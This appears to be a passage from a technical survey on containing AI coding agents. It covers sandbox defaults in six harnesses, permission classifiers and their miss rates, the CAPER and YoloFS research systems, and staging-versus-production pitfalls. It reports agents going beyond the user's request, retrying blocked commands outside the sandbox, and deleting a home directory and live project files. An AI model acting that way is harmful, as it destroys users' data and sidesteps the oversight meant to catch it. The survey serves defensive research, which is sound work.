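More isolation also requires more configuration. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested four general-purpose agents against attackers and concluded that running them securely takes detailed knowledge of the system. An operator worried only about the agent's mistakes, not attacks, has an easier task but still has to get the same settings right.

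### What six harnesses do by default

Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of six coding harnesses. "On, with fallback" means the harness offers to run a command without the sandbox if the command fails inside it.

| Harness | Sandbox for shell commands | Mechanism | Built-in file tools, inside the project | Built-in file tools, outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Off until the user turns it on | Bubblewrap | Ask before writing | Ask |
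| Codex | On, with fallback | Landlock | Allow | Ask before reading, refuse to write |
| Cursor | On, with fallback | Landlock | Allow | Allow |
| Gemini CLI | Off until the user turns it on | Docker | Ask before writing | Refuse |
| VS Code Copilot | Off until the user turns it on | Bubblewrap | Ask before writing | Refuse |
| OpenCode | None | None | Allow | Ask |

So a new user of four of these six products has no sandbox around the shell. Most of the harnesses also filter commands or ask for approval, but those checks happen before a command starts and can't limit what it does once it's running.

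The companies' later documentation agrees with the table for the two most reported products. In October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox was still off by default and unavailable on native Windows. Even when a user turns the sandbox on, Claude Code runs commands without it if, for example, Bubblewrap is missing, unless the user has set `failIfUnavailable`, which makes it exit instead. It is worth taking a minute to test the sandbox as Anthropic suggests, by asking the agent to create a file in the home directory.

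According to OpenAI's June 2026 documentation, Codex's sandbox is typically limited to the current workspace, and a separate policy sets when the agent must ask for permission. The "full access" setting removes both the sandbox and the permission requests, so someone who chooses it only to stop the requests also loses the sandbox.

Claude Code's sandbox has an "auto-allow" mode in which most sandboxed commands run without approval, even in the manual permission mode that would otherwise require it. An `rm` command still goes through the normal checks if the harness recognises that it targets a critical path, but one that deletes the wrong folder inside the project does not. Auto-allow is therefore more convenient, but it gives users less protection for the files they are working on.

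### Where the boundary gives way

Of the 290 complaints Zhong and colleagues collected, 41 involved a sandbox unsuited to the user's work. Some sandboxes stopped people from running tests, building projects or using a graphics processor. The harness then offered to run the command again without the sandbox, and after repeated offers, some users turned the sandbox off altogether.

Bubblewrap and Docker set which files a command can see before it starts, and a process under Landlock can add restrictions but never remove them. None of these tools can pause a running command to prompt the user about an unexpected file. The command has to fail and be restarted, and the quickest way to do that is to run it without any limits.

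In Anna's case, the errors about a read-only file system indicate that the command is wrong. An agent that mistakes them for a sandbox fault may ask to retry the same command outside the sandbox, where it would delete her home directory. In Claude Code's manual mode, the user gets a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed. In auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the retry. If Anna has already allowed that type of command, her rule also allows the unsandboxed retry.

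The second attempt also starts from a different state. Suppose a script renames `shop.db` to `shop.bak`, creates an empty `shop.db`, and then fails because the sandbox won't let it write to `/etc`. When the script runs again from the beginning without the sandbox, it renames the empty file to `shop.bak` and overwrites the only good copy. The sandbox didn't block the first run's changes to these files because they were in the workspace, where it allows writes.

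A narrower exception is usually possible. In Claude Code, the `allowWrite` setting opens one more directory and leaves the other limits in place. Both products can also be set to always run chosen commands outside the sandbox. OpenAI considers this often better than widening access for every command. It works for a tool with a small, predictable effect, but is riskier for something like `docker compose`, which starts groups of containers from a file in the project. The agent can edit that file inside the sandbox, then run `docker compose` outside it with the user's full permissions. `docker compose down -v`, a common cleanup command, also deletes the containers' stored data, including any database.

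Passwords and keys are the other weak point. Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the whole disk by default, including credential files, and it has no built-in list of credentials to hide. An agent asked to repair the staging site may find the production key in the same folder and use it. Users can list the files and variables to block. They can also have the sandbox give commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential in requests to chosen hosts. This keeps the secret out of logs, but the requests still work, including harmful ones such as a request to delete a server.

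### Two cleanups that reached the real files

The developer Sebastien Guillemot wanted to stop agents from filling the temporary directory `/tmp` with junk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*. Claude wrote a script to clean up after each agent, then tested whether the script would refuse to delete important directories. The script correctly rejected both `/tmp` and Guillemot's home directory. But the test's own cleanup step reused the variable that held the path under test, so it deleted the home directory.

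Guillemot interrupted the deletion too late but recovered most of the data from Git, session logs and other traces. A test of a deletion safeguard must assume that the safeguard may fail, so it should never use the path of a real home directory it can delete. In a container with nothing connected to it, the same bug would have destroyed only a few throwaway files.

In September 2026, another developer lost more despite taking more care. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that the developer asked Claude Code for eleven repairs to software that analyses past stock option prices. Claude Code was to copy the relevant files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten repairs went well. The eleventh involved replacing an old test environment, a "mirror" of the project, with a new one.

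The old mirror was only partly a copy. It held 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions to the live project. A junction is a Windows folder that leads to another directory on the same computer. Removing the junction itself is harmless, but deleting the files that appear inside it deletes the originals.

Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech news report, gives the clearest account of the mistake. The agent wrote a Python script to remove the old mirror and meant it not to follow symbolic links, which are pointers similar to junctions. But Windows distinguishes between the two, and Python's usual test for a symbolic link returns "false" for a junction. The script therefore treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted what it found. The developer has since removed the original Reddit post, so the details now depend on press reports.

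The script deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds, and 48,218 of them were live. It deleted about 540 files a second, too fast for anyone to read the output and stop it in time. The deleted files included the Git objects, which hold the contents of every saved version, so Git could not restore any of the 7,221 paths still listed in its index. The agent detected the damage itself and reported it to the developer straight away.

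Claude Code's sandbox could not have helped on native Windows. A Linux sandbox that allowed writes only to the mirror would have stopped a similar deletion through symbolic links, because the kernel follows a link to the real file before checking whether the command may change that file. But if the mirror and the live project had both been inside the writable workspace, the sandbox would have allowed the deletion. A virtual machine that held only the mirror would have been even safer, because the live files would not have been there for the links to reach.

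A dry run might have misled the developer, because paths through a junction begin with the junction's location. A simple list would have shown all 55,550 files as part of the mirror. The total would have been a better clue, since the mirror had only 7,332 files of its own.

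## Does running a command in a sandbox first lead to better approval decisions?

A sandbox limits the damage a command can do, but a person or a model still has to decide whether the command should run. They usually decide by reading the command's text. If the command has already run in a sandbox, they can also look at what it changed there.

### How well do people and classifiers judge a command's text?

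Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands.

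Anthropic tested for this loss of attention, known as approval fatigue, with 1,053 paid testers on a coding job. At one point in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so people guarding a real database may do better. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar trend among 400 repeat reviewers of AI-written code, who approved a larger share as they gained experience, although they also took longer.

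Approval prompts can also be hard to judge. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file outside the project, it requested approval for a script that included error handling and a search. It also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, and accepting would have let it edit any file in place.

Auto mode replaces the person with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower step then reasons about them. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the full process wrongly blocked 0.4%. It also missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The rate also depends heavily on the requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and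 colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version with deliberately ambiguous administrative requests, and the classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it judged.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to a forced push, which overwrites the shared history. A list of the command's effects might not have prevented these errors, because the classifier had already identified roughly what the command would do. Such a list is more useful when the danger isn't clear from the command's text.

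### The same `make clean` in two projects

Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to remove old build files and recompile. The agent proposes `make clean && make`, which runs recipes defined in the project's Makefile. In one project, the `clean` recipe deletes only `build/`, but in another it deletes `src/` and `.git/`, which hold the source code and its history. An approver who sees only the command can't tell which directories it will delete.

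This can happen without malice. Suppose the recipe is `rm -rf $(OUT)*`, and the developer's computer sets `OUT` to `build/`. On a new server where `OUT` is not set, `make` runs `rm -rf *` and deletes everything in the project except hidden files. The Makefile is the same on both machines, so even a reviewer who opens it may miss the problem. The dry run `make -n clean` would reveal it by printing the line with the variable filled in. But if the recipe calls a compiled program, `make -n` prints only the call.

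Auto mode's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so if the agent has just read the Makefile, the classifier still doesn't have its contents. Anthropic leaves the results out because they may contain an attacker's instructions, and because including them along with the agent's own messages made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic has since added some information about the system's state. For example, the classifier now receives the repository's current Git status before a command such as `git reset --hard`, which can discard uncommitted work.

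### How CAPER reaches a decision

Wu and colleagues built a system called CAPER, short for "consequence-aware permission", that runs each shell command before deciding whether to approve it. Suppose an agent proposes `make clean && make` in the project with the destructive recipe. The project is in a container without network access. CAPER takes a snapshot of the container and runs the command inside it, with a time limit. The agent doesn't see the output yet. While the command runs, the Linux tool `strace` records the system calls made by the command and every program it starts.

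Most of this record is irrelevant detail, such as programs loading their libraries. CAPER reduces it from a median of 62.5 KB to an "effects report" of 0.9 KB. The report lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and shows the changed lines of small text files. It also covers the command's output, attempts to connect to a network, and reads of files that probably contain passwords or keys, but it leaves out the secrets themselves. If the report gets too long, CAPER shortens it and gives the number of events omitted. For the command in this example, the report would show the loss of `src/` and `.git/`.

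A second language model, the approver, receives the user's request, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It answers "allow" or "block" and gives a short reason. If it allows the command, CAPER keeps the container as the command left it, discards the snapshot and passes the output to the agent. As with `try`, the command doesn't run a second time. If the approver blocks the command, CAPER starts a new container from the snapshot, tells the agent why the command was blocked and instructs it to look for a safer method instead of attempting the same operation in another form.

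In one test, a user asked for a database migration through `make migrate`, but the recipe also dropped three tables. The effects report showed the database file shrinking from 32 KB to 20 KB, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the original command. But file size is only a rough sign of damage. A migration that set every price in a shop to zero might not change it, and CAPER doesn't show which database rows changed.

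### Results on visible and hidden harm

Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on the SABER tasks and on YoloFS-Ext, a new benchmark they based on 13 small projects by Zhong and colleagues. In YoloFS-Ext, the user makes an ordinary request, such as cleaning up build files by running `./run.sh`. The command does this but also deletes or overwrites a file the request doesn't mention. The harmful code may be in a readable script, behind a Makefile, at the end of a chain of scripts, or in a compiled program without source code.

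Each of the 102 dangerous tasks has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a tool that does only what the user asked, so blocking that tool is always a mistake. These mistakes matter because an approver that blocked everything would prevent all harm but be useless.

The table gives percentages of tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash was the agent in every row. CARE relies mainly on written rules, and the next three systems are models that judge text.

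| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks completed safely | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7 | 71.6 | 17.6 | – |
| CARE | 15.0 | 69.6 | 15.7 | 2.0 |
| TS-Guard | 18.8 | 94.1 | 2.0 | 8.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6 | 62.7 | 18.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0 | 67.6 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8 | 62.7 | 7.8 | 3.9 |
| YoloFS | 21.2 | 35.3 | 22.5 | – |
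| CAPER inside Claude Code | 10.0 | 6.9 | 40.2 | 2.0 |
| CAPER | 6.7 | 7.8 | 60.8 | 1.0 |

When the harm was hidden, the systems that judged text were little better than no approval. Qwen3Guard blocked nothing on YoloFS-Ext, so its perfect record on the safe twins means little. TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of all commands but stopped the harmful one in only 8.8% of the dangerous tasks. It did worse than no approval, possibly because it blocked commands that the agent would have used to inspect the tool.

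The fairest comparison is between auto mode and the version of CAPER that runs inside Claude Code, since both used the same agent and approving model. CAPER reduced harm from 62.7% to 6.9% on YoloFS-Ext, but only from 14.8% to 10.0% on SABER, where the margins of error overlap slightly. The approving model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the comparison covers the method behind auto mode but not the exact product Anthropic sells.

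CAPER had no clear advantage over the best text-based systems in preventing deletions on SABER. In tasks about destroying data, the harm rate was 14.3% with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode, compared with 27.3% without approval. In tasks about damaging the file system, it was 10.6% with CAPER and 8.5% with CARE. With at most 84 tasks in each category, the differences between CAPER and these two systems amount to a few tasks. CAPER did much better at preventing code tampering (2.6%, against 17.5% for auto mode) and information leaks (4.3% against 18.5%). Its advantage probably doesn't extend to deletions because the text of a command such as `rm -rf src` or `DROP TABLE` already shows what it will destroy.

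Although CAPER improved safety, the agent safely completed fewer SABER tasks with it (48.6%) than without approval (57.4%), and it declined or paused to ask the user more often. CAPER blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks. SABER has no safe twins, so it's unclear how many of these blocks were mistakes. The 1.0% false-block rate was measured on tools that do exactly what the user asked, and it could be higher in messier work.

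### Can a model predict the effects instead?

Having a model read the code and predict what it will do would be simpler than running every command, which takes a container and a snapshot. ToolEmu, a 2024 system, used a language model to emulate tool calls and find an agent's risky actions. Wu and colleagues point out that the emulated result is what the model expects the call to do, which may differ from what the code does.

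The prediction test on YoloFS-Ext used the same model that served as CAPER's approver. Before each command ran, the model predicted its effects by reading the command and the files it referred to, following references up to three levels deep. It could not read compiled programs. The approver then received this prediction instead of the effects report.

| What the approver received | Harm (%) | Safe twins blocked (%) |
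|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1 | 52.0 |
| Command and full conversation | 17.6 | 61.8 |
| The same, plus predicted effects | 3.9 | 61.8 |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8 | 1.0 |

Predictions prevented harm at least as well as observation. The rates of 3.9% and 7.8% represent four and eight tasks, and that difference is too small to rank the two methods. But when the approver had only a prediction, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. It blocked every twin that used a compiled program, which is reasonable because it could not read the code. It also blocked 46.2% of the twins with a readable script, perhaps because it had no way to confirm that the prediction was complete.

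The main benefit of running the command first was fewer false alarms. This could also improve safety, because people are likely to ignore or switch off a system that blocks more than half of their harmless commands.

Giving the approver more context didn't always help. When it received only the command and its observed effects, harm fell to 1.0% and it blocked no safe twins. Adding the conversation raised harm to 7.8%. The user's request may have made the side effects look authorised, similar to the errors Anthropic found in auto mode. But the difference is seven tasks in a single set of runs, and in real work the approver needs the request to tell a wanted deletion from an unwanted one.

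When a weaker approving model had the effects report, its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report is useful only if the approver can recognise which changes are wrong. When Wu and colleagues removed the changed lines from the report, harmful overwrites rose from three tasks to ten, because a list of files shows an overwritten file only as modified. Harmful deletions hardly changed, since the list still shows them.

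### Do people decide better when they see the consequences?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 80 volunteers, who each approved or rejected 12 actions by an agent. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the attached file contained the raw invoices. Each participant saw one of four kinds of prompt.

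When the prompt gave a short description of the action, participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. This fell to 43.3% when the prompt included the exact details of the call, and to 32.5% when it also included the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. With a fourth prompt, which presented the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence in one place, participants approved 24.2%. The overall drop is large, but the difference between 32.5% and 24.2% could be due to chance.

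The median decision took 33.2 seconds when the prompt stated the consequence, up from 16.3 seconds with the short description. Participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8%, down from 91.7%). The sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so we can't tell whether people would still read the longer prompt after fifty others. The scenarios were office tasks, and an attacker's instructions caused some of the violations. Still, the study suggests that information about effects helps people as well as models, and that operators should save detailed prompts for the few commands that need them.

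### Can an agent be trusted to undo its own mistakes?

CAPER requires a separate approver before any change becomes permanent. YoloFS, a file system by Zhong and colleagues, relies first on the agent to correct itself. After each command, the agent sees a summary of the changed files and can undo the changes before the user commits anything. YoloFS can also pause a command to ask the user about a particular file, such as a private key.

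Zhong and colleagues first tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected and reversed the damage in eight of them without being told to look for it. Without YoloFS, the same agent failed in ten tasks and asked the user in the remaining one. In one task with YoloFS, a tool meant to check code style deleted two source files. The agent detected the unexpected deletion and restored the previous snapshot.

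In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. A deployment script copied the source code to a staging folder and then deleted the original, which the agent considered normal for a deployment. An installer replaced the project's settings with production defaults, and the agent judged the new settings safe. The user could still have rejected these changes in the final review.

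On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS also reduced Claude Code's average number of requests to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. Claude Code succeeded in 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. A program approved every request, so the test doesn't measure whether people make better decisions with YoloFS.

YoloFS seems to do worse in the later comparison by Wu and colleagues, where 35.3% of the 102 dangerous YoloFS-Ext tasks ended in harm. Harm occurred in 3 of the 66 tasks in which the agent went back to an earlier state and in 33 of the 36 in which it never did. The two studies' results are closer than they first appear, since the agent in the original tests failed to correct the damage in 3 of 11 tasks (27%). Wu and colleagues used a different agent model and recreated only the agent's side of YoloFS. They scored the uncommitted files before any final review, so the 35.3% is the share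 of tasks in which the user would still have had to catch the damage.

On SABER, harm was slightly higher with YoloFS (21.2%) than with no approval (19.7%). Wu and colleagues attribute this to credential leaks, which a rollback cannot undo. However, the margins of error overlap, and the two set-ups used different harnesses.

Both studies suggest that agents usually succeed in undoing damage once they recognise it. Their main weakness is failing to recognise it, because an agent that misunderstood the task may see the wrong result as correct. Wu and colleagues conclude that someone or something other than the agent should judge the changes before they become permanent. Their results only partly support this, since CAPER's approver was not only a different model from the agent but may also have been a better judge. With the weaker approver, CAPER's harm rate was 33.3%, close to the 35.3% for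 YoloFS. The approver's ability may therefore matter as much as its independence from the agent.

The agent did finish more work with CAPER. It safely completed 44.1% of the dangerous tasks even with the weaker approver, compared with 22.5% with YoloFS. CAPER restores the state from just before the blocked command and explains the problem, so the agent can try another method straight away.

### Delay and cost

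CAPER's model took a median of 3.2 seconds per approval with an effects report and 3.3 seconds without one. The slowest 5% of decisions took at least 6.4 seconds with the report and 11.4 seconds without it. The sandbox added about half a second for an allowed command and 1.5 seconds for a blocked one. A SABER task needed about ten approvals, so CAPER added roughly 40 seconds per task.

Model calls cost $0.006 per task for the agent alone, $0.017 with a second model as approver, and $0.019 when the approver also received the report, so most of the extra cost comes from the second model. A cent or two per task is trivial when the agent can delete a database. However, the projects were small, and a typical command ran for less than a tenth of a second. Taking snapshots and comparing files would probably take longer on a server with hundreds of gigabytes of data.

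### From coding projects to live servers

CAPER can restore only its container's files, which is why it disables the network. If an agent ran `ssh shop-server 'systemctl restart nginx'` or tried to delete a cloud disk, the report would show only a failed connection, not what the command would have done to the remote system. Wu and colleagues suggest sending such traffic to a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder response. The approver could then see the request, but the placeholder can't show whether the web server would restart properly. *Planarian* (2026) describes snapshots that cover remote state as well as local files, but these help only with remote systems that can return to an earlier state.

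Using CAPER directly on a live server could also cause downtime and data loss. If an agent's command empties the shop's web directory, the shop is offline while the approver considers the effects report, even if they then block the command. Restoring the snapshot could erase orders that customers placed in those few seconds. An operator can avoid both problems by running the command on a copy, but then the approved command has to run again on the real server. CAPER observes only one execution, and a script that depends on the date, the network or the amount of data may behave differently the second time. A single run also can't show what a newly installed scheduled job will do next week.

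CAPER checks only shell commands, so it doesn't check harmful changes made through the agent's file-editing tool. The approver is a language model that may answer the same question differently each time, and Wu and colleagues ran each system only once per task. The gap between 7.8% and 62.7% on hidden harm is probably too large to be due to chance, but small differences between systems might disappear if the tests were repeated. None of the tests measured damage on production servers.

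Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. People in an experiment caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, but they were approving routine work in a test environment. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, software practitioners reported watching an agent more closely when a task felt risky and less closely when they were tired or short of time. A reviewer who sees one production change a day, along with its effects, has a much better chance of catching an error than one who sees a hundred commands without their effects.

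For some database changes, an exact rule can replace the reviewer. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes EffectMatch, which holds a change in an open transaction and compares its effects with what the application approved. Suppose the application has approved changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid". The agent's command does this, but an automatic trigger in the database also creates a notification that nobody approved. EffectMatch finds the extra row and rolls back both changes. It doesn't run a command at all if it can't observe or block every way the command might make lasting changes.

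In tests on 206 business tasks, EffectMatch allowed every correct change and stopped every incorrect one that the researchers introduced. It needs a precise description of the permitted result in advance, and the agent must not write that description. A company can provide such a description for paying invoices or cancelling orders, but rarely for a request such as "find out why the server is slow and fix it".

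## When does a test in staging predict what happens in production?

An agent given an open-ended request, such as "find out why the server is slow and fix it", can try its commands in staging before running them in production. Staging is a different system, so how well the test predicts what happens in production depends on how closely the two systems match.

### Eight differences that can reverse a result

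Each command in this table works in staging but does harm when run unchanged in production. The database examples assume PostgreSQL.

| What differs | Command | In staging | In production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software version | `ALTER TABLE orders ADD COLUMN status text DEFAULT 'new'` | Version 17 adds the column at once | Version 10 rewrites the whole table and blocks it meanwhile |
| Configuration | `rm -rf /srv/shop/cache/*` | `cache` is an ordinary directory | `cache` is a link to a directory that also holds customers' uploads |
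| Data volume | `CREATE INDEX ON orders (customer_id)` | Indexes 1,000 orders instantly | Blocks new orders while it indexes 200 million |
| Data content | `DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%'` | Deletes the test accounts | Also deletes `maria@contest.example` |
| Permissions | `cd /srv/shop/old; rm -rf *` | Deletes the old files | `cd` fails, and `rm` empties whatever directory the shell was in |
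| Traffic | `ALTER TABLE orders DROP COLUMN notes` | Finishes at once | Waits for a long report to finish, while every later query waits behind it |
| External services | `./retry-payments --all` | The payment company's test mode moves no money | Charges some customers twice |
| Time | `find /backup -name '*.sql' ! -name "*$(date +%F)*" -delete` | At noon, keeps today's backup and deletes the rest | At ten past midnight, before the nightly backup, deletes them all |

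Some of these commands could be written more safely. For instance, replacing the semicolon with `&&` makes `rm` run only if `cd` succeeds. But the staging test gives an agent no reason to rewrite any of them, because they all pass.

*SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) describes a problem with data volume in a system that helps security staff respond to intrusions. The system had to load records of logins between computers into a database. Loading 100,000 records took 38 seconds. Loading a million took 941 seconds, 25 times as long for ten times the data, and the full 24 million ran into a six-hour limit. A few central servers appear in a large share of all logins, so the parallel workers kept waiting for each other to release the same database entries. The paper reports that the loading speed fell about a hundredfold, but its timings show a fall of less than threefold. Even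 that was enough to turn the two and a half hours projected from the smallest load into at least six. After the team changed the method to avoid the waiting, the full load took 14 minutes.

A test can also mislead when the copy matches production perfectly. Hu and colleagues point out that resetting a database is routine in development but catastrophic in production. The reset does the same thing in both places, so whoever judges the test has to consider what the command would destroy if the data were real. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that the Docker containers in their benchmark don't fully reproduce cloud permissions, long-running services or company policies. An agent's own container tests are likely to have the same gaps.

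Agents sometimes adapt when production differs from staging. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) took terminal tasks with a known solution and, without telling the agent, changed one thing the solution relied on, for example by making a directory read-only. GPT-5.5's success rate fell from 97.0% to 74.5% on one set of tasks and from 88.8% to 79.7% on another. The average falls across seven models were 30.7 and 16.5 percentage points.

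These figures don't show how often a difference matters, because Singh and colleagues kept only changes that made the original solution fail. A script that replayed that solution would have failed every time, so the agents did much better. On a live server, however, an agent that improvises after a failure runs untested commands, and stopping is often safer. Telling the agents about the change recovered a substantial part of the lost performance, so an operator who knows how staging differs from production should list the differences for the agent.

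### Mistakes that a separate copy misses

The best evidence on how much a separate copy misses comes from a study of human operators. For *Understanding and Dealing with Operator Mistakes in Internet Services* (2004), Nagaraja, Oliveira and colleagues built an online auction service with two web servers, five application servers and a database. They recruited 21 volunteers: 14 graduate students, five professional programmers and two members of their department's operations staff. Following written instructions, the volunteers added a server, moved the database to a faster machine, upgraded a web server or repaired a fault the researchers had introduced. Simulated customers used the service while they worked.

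In 43 experiments, the volunteers made 42 mistakes, including 24 wrong configurations and 14 incorrect restarts. Of the 14 people who added a server, only two did so without a mistake. Nineteen mistakes slowed the service immediately, but others did no visible damage at first. For example, three novices started a new application server correctly but forgot to add its name to the last line of a web server's configuration file. The new server never received a request, and nobody noticed because the other servers could handle the load.

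Nagaraja and colleagues built a "validation slice", an isolated part of the live system. An operator takes a web server out of service, works on it and moves it into the slice. There it receives copies of real requests, and a program compares its replies with those of a server known to work. Users never see these replies, unlike those of a canary, which is a small part of production that receives a change first. If the replies match, the operator puts the server back into service without changing its configuration again.

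They estimate that this method would have caught 28 of the 42 mistakes (about two-thirds), while testing on a separate copy would have caught only 17 (40%). The difference is mainly due to mistakes operators can make when they repeat a change on the live system. For example, adding an application server requires editing a list on every web server. An operator can edit the list correctly in the copy but forget to edit it in production, and testing on the copy can't reveal that.

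The 28 is better supported than the 17. The researchers replayed 40 of the mistakes from scripts, and the slice caught 26. They counted two more that they couldn't reproduce as caught, because these resembled mistakes the slice had detected. The 17 is their judgement of what an offline test would have found, which they didn't run. In eight further experiments, students used the slice themselves, and it caught six of nine mistakes.

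Mistakes without immediate effects were the hardest to catch. In the replays, the slice detected 22 of the 29 mistakes with immediate effects but only 4 of the 11 without, and it found those four only when the researchers tested the new server together with the existing ones. The mistakes it missed also include unnecessary restarts. A database works normally after an unnecessary restart, so comparing its replies doesn't reveal the mistake.

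Copying the requests raised processor use on a live web server by 24 to 39 percentage points, or by 13 to 22 if the system copied less. Capturing the state of a large database might require taking it out of service, so the method is least practical for the part of the system where a wrong command can do the most damage. The method also needs a correct reply to compare with, which doesn't exist when the change is supposed to alter the replies.

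An agent may make fewer transfer mistakes than these volunteers if it copies the tested files to production instead of writing them again. The exact percentages probably don't apply to agents or to today's software. But an agent that adds a server still has to update a list elsewhere, and a test that covers only the new server won't show whether it did.

### Keeping staging close to production

Describing infrastructure in code removes many differences in versions and configuration between staging and production. With a tool such as Terraform, a team builds both environments from the same files and varies only a few values, such as the number of servers. This works as long as people change the servers only through the code. Otherwise differences build up, which engineers call drift. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) reports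 that engineers bypass the code to fix outages quickly, try out different settings and switch on extra logging while they look for a fault. *RIVA* (2026) adds automatic scaling and faults during the original set-up as causes of drift.

Suppose an engineer moves the shop's server to a larger machine type through Amazon's website during an outage and never updates the Terraform code. A month later, an agent adds a label to the server in that code. In staging, `terraform apply` only adds the label. In production, it also shuts the server down and moves it back to the smaller type, because Terraform treats the code as correct. The staging test can't catch this because nobody made the emergency change there. A dry run against production with `terraform plan` would list both changes, so the agent needs to do that as well as the staging test.

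Running such a plan every night is a simple way to detect drift, but it misses objects that aren't in the state file, such as a second database somebody created by hand. Some commercial tools search the whole cloud account for these objects. Yang and colleagues note that this takes constant requests to the cloud provider, which cost money and can exceed the provider's limits, and that changes still show up late.

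The researchers' own system, NSync, instead reads the cloud provider's log of changes and uses a language model to work out what the engineer intended and update the code to match. The researchers tested it on 372 cases of drift that they created in five Terraform projects. At least one of NSync's three attempts was correct in 97% of cases, compared with 71% for an ordinary Claude agent. NSync's first attempt was correct about 80% of the time, so somebody has to check its updates, especially as it can't try them out on the live system.

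Code doesn't reproduce the data, so operators clone the database. A full copy of a large database can take hours; GitLab needed 18 hours to restore its own. Many storage systems can instead make a copy-on-write clone in seconds. The clone shares the original's data, and the system stores only the changed parts separately. If an agent changes 2 GB of a 300 GB database, the clone takes up roughly 2 GB. Some database services offer such clones as "branches", which a developer can create for one test and then delete.

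Of the commands in the table, a clone would expose the slow `CREATE INDEX` and let somebody see that the `DELETE` removes real customers. It wouldn't expose the `DROP COLUMN` that waits for another query, because nobody else is using the clone. A clone also starts going out of date as soon as it's created, and if it shares disks with the original, a heavy test can slow down the live shop.

The larger problem is privacy, because a clone contains every customer's name, address and orders. When an agent queries the clone, the harness passes the results to the model, which often runs on another company's computers. A clone connected to a working mail server can also send test messages to real customers, so operators have to replace the mail server and similar services with harmless substitutes, which makes staging less like production.

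Masking replaces personal details with invented ones, which makes the data less realistic. If every address becomes something like `user4711@example.com`, a command that deletes addresses containing "test" finds nothing, so the test doesn't reveal that the command would delete Maria's account in production. Masking can also remove duplicates, empty fields and unusual characters, which are common reasons for a command to fail. Keeping more of these patterns gives a better test but makes it easier to work out who somebody is. Under EU law, data that somebody can still link to a person using additional information generally remains personal data, so masking doesn't always free a company from its legal duties.

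Sometimes a read-only query on the production database is enough. A read-only account could run `SELECT count(*) FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%'`. If the shop has 12 test accounts and the query returns 340, the `DELETE` with the same `WHERE` clause is wrong. The agent can learn this from the count without seeing any customer's email address.

Privacy rules can also leave whole groups out of a copy. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested new OpenAI models on past ChatGPT conversations. They left out business customers, users who had not allowed this use of their data, and, for technical reasons, all conversations with attached files. They warn that their estimates best represent the conversations that remained. Similarly, a company that removes its largest customers from a staging database for confidentiality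 also removes the accounts with the most data.

### Simulated copies of a network

A company can't easily build a second copy of a network with thousands of routers, so some researchers give agents a simulated one, often called a digital twin. *Aether* (Auge, Betts and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Cisco and the telecoms company Swisscom, compares the options. A mathematical model can use the configuration files to calculate where data would go. It covers large networks but doesn't include traffic. Emulation runs the routers' actual software, which is more faithful but needs far more computing power. Physical copies are the most faithful but the smallest. The Aether system uses models and simulation, with emulation planned.

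In Aether, agents based on GPT-4o read the description of a planned change, write a test plan and run the tests on a snapshot of the network with the change applied. A person makes the final decision. If the same part of the live network changes in the meantime, the operator has to update the snapshot and repeat the affected tests.

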